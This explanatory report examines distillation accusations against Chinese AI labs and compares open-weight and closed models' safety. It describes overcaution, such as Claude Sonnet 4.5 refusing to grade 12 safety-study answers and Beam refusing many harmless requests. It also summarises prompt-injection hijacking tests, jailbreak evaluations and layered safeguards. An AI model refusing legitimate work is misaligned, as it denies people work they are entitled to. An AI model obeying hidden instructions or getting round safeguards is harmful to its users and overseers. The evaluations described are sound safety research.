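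| Developer accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

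The smaller Alibaba figure comes from a letter to two US senators, described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The larger one is in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

For comparison, Olmo 3's SFT set has about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax volumes could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect. The effect doesn't depend only on volume. DeepSeek's total is close to the 4 billion tokens that can be enough to distil R1, but DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it had less to learn. The token counts also depend heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. If the average were only 1,000 tokens,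 Alibaba's larger total would fall to 151 billion.

Anthropic says it identified the three labs from IP addresses, request metadata, and shared infrastructure, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use, while DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics and write out the reasoning behind finished responses.

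Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted up to August. By then it was accusing seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, among them. It also describes labs buying transcripts from resellers and feeding their own users' conversations into Claude. Two days before Anthropic's report, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures quantifies how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI.

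The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported no public response from any of the three labs named in February, and Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about either accusation. China's commerce ministry said the US government's claims had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report for the state-run Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a former head of research at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

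Both sides have a lot at stake. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that the labs' rapid progress is not evidence against those limits because it depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it has not published a measurement of how much. Chinese developers want customers and investors to credit their own engineering, and the Chinese government wants the export limits lifted.

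### The claims about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The evidence about particular models is thinner. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports this without giving their basis for it, and Z.ai did not respond. Anthropic's September list gives the suspicion some support because it includes Zhipu, another name for Z.ai. But evidence that the company collected Claude's outputs doesn't show that it used them in GLM-5.2.

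In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

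Raschka's lag for Amazon's Ergo implies that Fable 5 first came out around 9 June. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic disabled its latest Fable and Mythos models worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted them on 12 June. Moonshot could therefore have collected outputs for a few days in June, in addition to the 15 days. The total is still too short to pretrain a large model, though it might be enough to add data to a late stage of post-training. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, judges that Fable 5 probably had no impact on either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. However, Xian's reply addresses only Fable, not Anthropic's earlier claim about 3.4 million exchanges involving older Claude models.

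The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the model's weak cyber scores as a further sign of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. The weak scores could also result from the developer doing little cyber training.

### Can anyone detect borrowing from the outside?

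Open models sometimes claim to be Claude or ChatGPT, a sign that they were trained on text from those models. According to Lambert, this happens because a model trained to predict a teacher model's text also learns the phrases that recur in it. Ai2 ran into this problem while developing Olmo 3. Developers can filter out such phrases, so a model that never makes this claim may still have been trained on a closed model's output.

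An open model can pick up a closed model's wording or reasoning even if its developer never collected the closed model's outputs, so similarity is weaker evidence of deliberate distillation than it seems. People post AI-written answers on the web, and public datasets such as WildChat contain conversations with ChatGPT. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says reasoning traces are all over the internet. A model may also pick up a closed model's habits by training on the outputs of another open model that has them.

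Bayes' rule shows how much a match should change our minds:

odds of borrowing after a match = odds before × P(match if it borrowed) / P(match if it didn't)

As the web fills with AI text, a model calling itself Claude becomes weaker evidence that it borrowed from Claude. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model borrowed, and that 80% of models that borrowed would sometimes call themselves Claude. If 5% of other models would too, seeing the model do so raises the probability that it borrowed to 94%. If web text has raised that 5% to 40%, the probability rises only to 67%.

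The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites work by Chinese academics, who have no obvious reason to take Anthropic's side, as showing that Chinese models had been distilled from Western ones. Even if this is right, we would still need to know how much distillation improved the models.

Account records are the best evidence of deliberate collection because they link requests to people and dates, but outsiders can't inspect them, and they don't show what happened to the outputs. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary work. Lambert told Shao that nearly all the researchers at the Chinese labs he visited use Claude for programming. Anthropic says extraction looks different, with tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts. That pattern is a good reason to doubt that those requests were ordinary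 work, but Anthropic hasn't published how it decided which exchanges to count.

### Does reinforcement learning matter more?

Lambert doesn't deny that Chinese labs use text from closed models, but he argues that it helps most at the start of post-training. A developer can use perhaps a million prompts with good responses to give its model an initial grasp of a new domain, such as research-level physics. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. A closed model can't do the reinforcement learning for the developer, because the developer's model has to learn from its own attempts.

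In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) calls the focus on distillation a blind spot because RL environments now matter so much. He expects followers to keep up on the main benchmarks as long as they can build or buy environments resembling them. Beren similarly argues that success in reinforcement learning usually depends on varied tasks and reliable scoring. DeepSeek had shown with an early version of R1 that a base model could learn to reason without any example traces, though less efficiently. He therefore expects that cutting off access to American models would do Chinese labs little harm.

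The two explanations overlap, because a closed model could also help a follower build the environments that Lambert considers decisive. According to Anthropic, labs also extract outputs to create tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Lambert replies that the grading involved very few samples, probably for a small experiment, and that using a model as expensive as Fable throughout a large run would be unaffordable. That seems right for the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, but a larger role is harder to rule out at Alibaba's reported volumes.

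Stronger teachers don't always produce better students. Lambert reports that the leading fully open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model often works best. This makes it harder to infer a student's gain from its teacher's quality. It also means that a good open teacher might replace Claude with little loss in the student's performance.

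Lambert and Beren have a stake in this too. Lambert's employer, Ai2, relies on synthetic data, and he worries that rules against distillation would hurt academics and small companies. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. Lambert wants people to distinguish paying for ordinary access from tricking a model into revealing hidden reasoning, and says he doesn't know how much of each the Chinese labs do.

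A model can outperform the one it was distilled from, so a benchmark win doesn't show that the winner learned nothing from the other model. Lambert believes that Anthropic's Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. A White House memo in April claimed that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) disputed this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, using GLM 5.1's cyber skills as an example.

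### Training the same model with and without closed outputs

Measuring the share would require training one base model twice, with everything the same except the closed models' outputs. The share of the post-training gain that depends on them would be

(score with − score without) / (score with − base score)

The share of an open model's performance that comes from closed models depends on what would replace their outputs in the training data. Suppose post-training raises a model's score from 20 to 70. If the developer removes the closed models' outputs without replacing them, the score might be 60, so those outputs account for 10 of the 50 points gained, or 20%. If the developer replaces them with outputs from an open teacher, the score might be 68, which lowers the share to 4%. The 20% figure describes what the model learned from closed outputs, but the 4% figure is more relevant to predicting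 whether a ban on training on them would widen the gap, because it describes what the developer would lose without access to them.

The comparison should also come after reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same maths questions using distillation, reinforcement learning or both. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every model but one. Doing both worked best, though they tried this only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise the chance that a model would solve a question at least once in many attempts. That gives reinforcement learning more correct attempts to reward, which helps explain why the two work well together.

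In another experiment, Javaheri and colleagues made a teacher's outputs worse. When the damage was mild, cutting the teacher's own performance by 30%, the student did worse immediately after distillation than one trained on undamaged outputs. After reinforcement learning, it nearly matched that student and outperformed one that had never had a teacher. Comparing the students before reinforcement learning would therefore have exaggerated how much the teacher's quality mattered. The student had only half a billion parameters and both models were open, so the result may not carry over to Kimi K3.

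No such ablation exists for a frontier model. Moonshot or Alibaba could run one, but outsiders can't, because they have neither the training data nor a list of which parts came from closed models. Even the developer would struggle to create a version with no closed-model outputs. Beren notes that Microsoft recently made a point of training a model to reason without reasoning traces from other models, but doubts that the company managed to remove all such traces from its pretraining data.

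The closest thing to an overall estimate is Epoch AI's rough judgement that distillation could let a developer get close to the frontier's general capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. One of Epoch AI's examples is Olmo 3, which beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats that saving as an upper limit because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's pipeline. Its evidence mixes savings in data with savings in model size, and it calls its conclusion a weak guess.

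If open-model labs lost access to closed models, that would be a natural experiment. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted the seven labs' campaigns, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. By Raschka's measure, that model had a shorter lag at release than Kimi K3, so there is no sign yet of a slowdown. But Moonshot may have collected its data before the disruption, or found another way to get access.

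## Are open-weight models less safe as released?

Most of the open-weight models tested refuse fewer dangerous requests than the best closed models and are easier to hijack when they work as agents. But the developer seems to matter more than whether the weights are open. On a broad index of dangerous behaviour, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 did better than closed models from Google and xAI, while models from DeepSeek and Mistral did far worse.

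Model-level safeguards are safe behaviours trained into the weights, such as refusing to help make a weapon. Closed labs add system-level safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. People who download an open-weight model get only the model-level safeguards. Most tests compare the download with the closed lab's full service, so they measure the safety of what users get rather than the quality of each side's safety training.

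### What developers disclose about safety training

Closed labs have published a good deal about their safety methods but very little of their data. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a document that explains how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits. Other developers can use these findings, but they would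 have to produce their own safety data because Claude's is private.

Closed labs also publish long safety reports on their main models. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), written by the security firm Superagent, notes that there are almost no dedicated independent studies of open-weight models.

One open-weight developer, the American company Reflection, has described its safety training in unusual detail. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained one copy of its base model for agent work and another for safety and general alignment, then merged them with much the same technique that DeepSeek used to combine V4's specialists. For the safety copy's SFT data, it adapted OpenAI's method:

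1. A model reads Reflection's safety policy and a request, then writes several answers with its reasoning.
2. An AI judge discards answers that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.
3. Another model rewrites the reasoning so that it no longer recites the policy.
4. The safety copy trains on the results without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the principles instead of looking them up.

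The team repeated the process in rounds, each time searching for prompts that made the latest model misbehave or refuse needlessly and adding them to the next round's data. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the SFT set.

Reinforcement learning came next, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge rewarded the model for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones or redirecting them safely. Some of the harmful requests were jailbreaks, and for these the judge also saw the plain request without the jailbreak. Reflection made some of the tasks itself and bought others from vendors, so open developers can probably buy at least some of the human safety data that closed labs use.

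Each stage involved a trade-off. Reinforcement learning raised the share of harmful requests refused by 8.3% but lowered the share of harmless requests answered by 10.5%. Merging the two copies then reversed much of this, with changes of −4.4% and +9.9%. If these relative changes compound, the overall effect since SFT was

harmful requests refused: 1.083 × 0.956 = 1.035

harmless requests answered: 0.895 × 1.099 = 0.984

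or about 3.5% more refusals of harmful requests and 1.6% fewer answers to harmless ones.

Model size also mattered. In an earlier experiment, Reflection kept the data and recipe the same but increased the safety copy from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. Wrongful refusals fell by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A lab's larger model might therefore refuse fewer harmless requests even if the lab's safety recipe were no better.

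Fully open projects publish their safety training examples, so outsiders can check what the training does. This is how Geng and colleagues found that preference training on Ai2's own data lowered Tülu 3's resistance to jailbreaks. People outside Anthropic can't run that kind of experiment on Claude.

Some open-weight developers disclose almost nothing about safety. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and CAISI found that the company had reported no results on refusals or agent security. GLM-5.2 does refuse many harmful requests, so the lack of disclosure doesn't mean Z.ai skipped safety training.

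### Which requests does GLM-5.2 refuse?

In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in several ways:

| Test | GLM-5.2's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak | Not a clear weakness |
| 10 exploit development tasks | Refused none | Opus 4.7 refused similar work in a separate test by SaferAI |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered many | More than US models, fewer than other Chinese models |
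| Hijacking with public attacks | Never hijacked | Better than other open-weight models |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Held out for a while | Longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed US models |

For the jailbreak test, CAISI tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks on each model and used the most effective one. It also counted how many relevant keywords each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help but say nothing useful. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The biology test likewise measured how willing the model was to answer and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct.

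In a hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. CAISI hid them in emails, calendar events and documents, and chose the best of 31 public attacks for each model. It then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, but tried this with only one malicious task and one hiding place, so the ranking from the tailored attacks is based on a narrow test.

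GLM-5.2's cyber results make sense if the model responds mainly to stated intentions. The 30 requests it mostly refused had an obviously malicious purpose, but the exploit tasks did not. Security researchers also write exploits to test their own software, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them.

The nonprofit SaferAI similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, The Next Web reports. Dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it. This is strong evidence that the two models behave differently on such tasks, but not that GLM-5.2 never refuses.

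The results are weaker evidence about post-training than they seem, because CAISI's safeguard tests left the closed models' public filters on and gave GLM-5.2 none. That setup matches how people would use each model. In CAISI's capability tests, with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so safety training evidently hadn't stopped either closed model from writing exploits. On this kind of task, much of the closed models' safety advantage probably comes from filters rather than better safety training.

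Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network. They again tested the closed models without filters, so the assessment doesn't show which requests the public versions would have blocked.

### Deception and manipulation

A model can refuse every request for a weapon and still deceive its user. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 open and closed models on a wider range of behaviour than refusal. Its index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, which includes deception and power-seeking.

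The researchers score only modified versions of the questions to limit contamination. First they change a question's wording, tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Then they place the same request in an invented workplace scenario, with documents and some pressure to complete the task. The average score combines the two kinds of test. The worst-case score averages a model's lowest result on each question. Higher scores indicate safer models. The table shows some of the models.

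| Model | Weights | Modified questions | Workplace scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 65.9 |
| GLM-5 | Open | 80.1 | 85.8 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 78.3 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 58.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 79.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
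| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 75.2 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Open | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

The models differ more in the scenarios than on the modified questions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost six points higher in the scenarios, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored more than 17 points lower. A test with only direct questions would therefore understate the difference between them.

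On the researchers' dashboard, Anthropic scored 75.4 for loss of control, Z.ai 65.0, OpenAI 64.4, xAI 60.2, Google 52.9, DeepSeek 38.8 and Mistral 25.2. Anthropic also had the best score for manipulation, at 59.8, while Google's 37.4 was close to DeepSeek's 35.0. Some developers' scores combine open and closed models, but all the Z.ai and DeepSeek models in the index are open-weight.

The loss-of-control results deserve less confidence than the overall ranking. Two AI judges graded most of the open-ended answers, and people checked only five of the loss-of-control responses. A human reviewer found that 83% of a sample of modified items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Filters on the developers' services may also improve the closed models' scores.

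There is also a question of what "safer" should mean. Emmerson and colleagues let readers combine a model's safety score *s* with its capability score *c*:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where *w* is the weight given to capability. With *w* at 0.5, a capable model that scores 80 for safety and 50 for capability gets 63. A weaker model with a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 20 gets 69, although it behaves worse. Since closed models tend to be more capable, giving capability more weight makes open-weight models look better by comparison. It also mixes up how a model behaves with what it could do, so the scores in the table are more useful for judging safety training.

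Comparative evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, is even scarcer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index for open and closed models but leaves sycophancy and deception for later versions. Neither Emmerson and colleagues nor CAISI tested a fully open model such as Olmo 3.

The nearest substitute is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which comes with much of its training data, but the evidence on its safety conflicts. It scored 94.65 on a security index in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), almost the same as Claude Opus 5's 94.68 and above GPT-5.4 Mini's 92.37. However, Superagent's study for Ubicloud found Claude Opus 4.8 safer than Nemotron 3 Ultra, especially when an automated attacker adapted to the model's responses. The study attributes part of the difference to what the open models revealed in their reasoning. Closed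 services usually hide the full reasoning, so some of their advantage may come from hiding it rather than from safer training.

### Openness, developer or country?

The best way to isolate the effect of openness is to compare open and closed models from the same company. In Emmerson and colleagues' results, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b averaged 83.5, while its two closed models averaged 83.7 and 85.6. Google's open Gemma 4 averaged 72.4, and its closed Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 73.7. The open models scored at most about two points below the closed ones, whereas GLM-5 and Mistral Small 4, both open-weight, differed by 38 points.

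Two companies are a small sample, and both also sell closed models, so they may apply the same safety methods to everything they release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, for example, describes how the company studied the risks of gpt-oss before release by deliberately training copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. A company that releases only open-weight models may have fewer safety staff, or fewer customers who demand such work. Openness could therefore affect safety indirectly, even if publishing weights doesn't make a model behave worse.

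Closed models also vary greatly in safety. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four closed models. The cost varied by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web.

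Earlier models showed the same spread. *A Safety Report*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, gives GPT-5.2 a worst-case safety score of 82% under attack, compared with 12% for ByteDance's closed Doubao 1.8 and 4% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Cisco's *proprietary problems* found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time across 15 closed models. Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points less vulnerable to such attacks with its reasoning mode on, so the choice of mode could change its ranking against an open-weight model.

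Safety also varies widely among open-weight models. Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, published its first safety ranking for agents on 3 December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse out of 180,000 real conversations and tested each one five times on 15 open-weight models in a sealed-off computer. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

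Some requests failed once but worked on another attempt. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts for 68.3% of requests. If its attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the figure would have been

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ = 95%

so the model must refuse some requests fairly consistently. A test that tries each request once will still miss many that an attacker could get through by asking again.

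Arena also found that models complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call but only 2.1% of those that began with text. One possible reason is that training agents to act quickly makes them less likely to stop and refuse. But a model that is about to refuse will begin with text anyway, so the figures don't show that making agents write first would make them safer.

A simple contrast between American and Chinese models overstates how much nationality explains. Among Chinese developers, MiniMax's model complied five times as often as Moonshot's, and Z.ai did far better than DeepSeek on Emmerson and colleagues' index. Mistral did worst of all on that index, although it is based in France and subject to the EU's AI law.

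National rules may still affect how models handle particular topics. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford said China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. That fits CAISI's finding that the Chinese models it tested answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did. In the US, a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. American developers could therefore face different expectations depending on whether they publish their weights.

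None of this removes the average difference. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in another comparison of how leading models behave as agents. But anyone choosing a model would learn more from its own results than from whether its weights are open.

### Has the difference narrowed?

The best open-weight models seem to have become safer since 2025, though the evidence comes from different tests. In September 2025, CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on US models to follow an attacker's instructions. Ten months later, GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even when CAISI used a jailbreak,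 and none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it.

The improvement has been uneven. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, had one of the lowest worst-case scores on Emmerson and colleagues' index. A newer model from the same developer isn't always safer. GLM-5.2 averaged three points lower than GLM-5, and among closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 scored four points lower than Grok 4.3.

Developers may be taking more care as their models become more dangerous. In August, Axios reported that Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and planned to use the time to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. Z.ai hadn't published a safety framework for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. However, a short delay is only weak evidence that its safety training improved, and the closed labs were improving their safeguards at the same time.

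Arena plans to test closed models next, using the same method it used for 15 open-weight models. If it repeats the test as new models come out, it could measure changes in the safety difference between open and closed models more directly than comparing CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek and Z.ai does.

### How much do wrongful refusals cost?

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. Artificial Analysis therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and combines the two results, giving more weight to refusing the harmful ones. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out questions where the right response is a matter of judgement.

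Reflection also reports both rates for Beam, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. No other open-weight model in the comparison beat it on both measures. The scoring rule is similar to the one Reflection used as a reward to train Beam, which gives Beam an advantage over models whose developers followed a different policy.

At those rates, if Beam received 10,000 requests like those in the test and a tenth were harmful, it would answer 111 of the 1,000 harmful requests and refuse 1,665 of the 9,000 harmless ones, or 15 wrongful refusals for each harmful request answered. That might be a good trade-off if the harmful requests were about biological weapons, but a poor one if they were about minor fraud. The ratio also depends heavily on the assumption that a tenth of requests are harmful, and the share is probably much lower in ordinary use.

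Wrongful refusals affect safety work too. Emmerson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade answers, but it refused to grade 12 of the 95 answers they used to compare its grades with human ratings. Ten of the 12 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the check on Claude's grading was weakest for this topic, where mistakes could matter most.

A model that refuses less can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They disagree partly about how quickly defenders can use what a model finds, which none of these refusal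 tests measures.

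## Should safeguards outside the model count?

Safeguards outside the model should count when we compare what people can use or misuse, because they stop many requests that the model would answer. We should exclude them when we compare how well developers train their models. Closed labs have a large advantage when safeguards count, but no evaluator has compared training alone across leading models from rival companies.

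### What happens to a dangerous request

On a well-protected closed service, a dangerous request has to get past several system-level safeguards as well as the model itself:

1. **Account checks.** The company decides who can use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.
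2. **Input classifier.** A separate, usually smaller model reads the request and estimates how likely it is to be dangerous. Above a set threshold, the service blocks it or passes it to a backup model.
3. **The model.** It may refuse because of its safety training.
4. **Output classifier.** Another classifier reads the answer and can stop it before the user sees it. Some services also check the model's reasoning.
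5. **Monitoring.** Software and staff look for patterns across many requests, such as an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces.
6. **Bans.** The company closes the accounts of people who misuse the model.
7. **Repair.** When an attack succeeds, staff can update the classifiers or the model, and every user gets the new version. Anthropic invites security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

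Some invented numbers show how much the layers can add. Suppose the input classifier misses 10% of dangerous requests, the model answers 20% of those it receives, and the output classifier misses 10% of the resulting answers. If the layers fail independently, the share of dangerous requests that get a useful answer is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002

or one in 500. Someone running the same model alone would get an answer to one in five. Real layers don't fail independently, since wording that fools a classifier may also fool the model, so the true figure for the full service would be higher than one in 500.

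Bans matter because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *b*, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + b(1 − p))

With *p* at 0.002 and *b* at 0.1, that is about 2%. Without bans, it approaches 100% as attempts increase. Bans make misuse slower and more expensive but don't end it, because an attacker can open new accounts, as Anthropic's complaint about 24,000 fraudulent ones shows.

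When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguard included in the download is the model's trained refusals, which people who have the weights can remove. As AISI points out, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, and a developer that publishes weights also loses the ability to withdraw the model. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* shows more than 410,000 downloads in a month, so deleting the original files would achieve little.

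### Which safeguards did CAISI switch off?

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the closed models' capability with their system-level safeguards off, because a blocked request doesn't show what a model could have done. It measured their safety with the safeguards on.

GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either case, and every model kept its trained refusals throughout.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Question | Did CAISI test this? |
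|---|---|---|---|
| Filters off, capability tests | Weights alone | What can each model do? | Yes |
| Filters on, safety tests | Weights alone | How much dangerous help can the public get? | Yes |
| Filters on, safety tests | Developer's own service | Which company runs the safer service? | No |
| Filters off, safety tests | Weights alone | Whose safety training works better? | No |

Only the last row matters for comparing post-training pipelines, and CAISI's safety results can't fill it in. In the exploit development test, for example, CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, out of a maximum of 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. A low count for a closed model could be due to its training, its filters or both.

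CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2's open weights on its own cloud servers, choosing that version because Z.ai seemed to use it for its customers. It did not test Z.ai's service or any other company's copy, and warned that those might give different results, especially on safety. The finding that GLM-5.2 complied with requests to develop exploits therefore applies to the downloaded weights, and Z.ai's own service might have blocked the same requests.

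Results meant for one of these questions can easily be misused to answer another. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports CAISI's September results for GLM-5.3. The model scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best US score, again with the US models' safeguards off. The closed side has a large lead in capability, but anyone with suitable hardware can run GLM-5.3, while very few people can use the US models without their filters. The 100% is therefore mostly irrelevant to estimating the danger from ordinary members of the public.

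### Which side has the advantage?

The advantage depends on how someone gets access to the open-weight model. In this table, the comparison is always with a well-protected closed service.

| Access to the open-weight model | Advantage | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Closed | The download has trained refusals but no filters, monitoring or bans |
| Developer's official service | Unclear | Both companies can use every layer, and independent comparisons are lacking |
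| Third-party host | Usually closed | The host chooses the safeguards, and many hosts have little reason to add any |
| Determined misuser with the weights | Closed, by the widest margin | The misuser can make unlimited attempts and remove the refusals, and nobody can ban them or repair their copy |

As described, Z.ai's official service for GLM-5.3 has safeguards similar to a closed lab's. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can also ban customers. On its official service, an open-weight developer is at a disadvantage only if its safeguards are worse, which outsiders would have to test.

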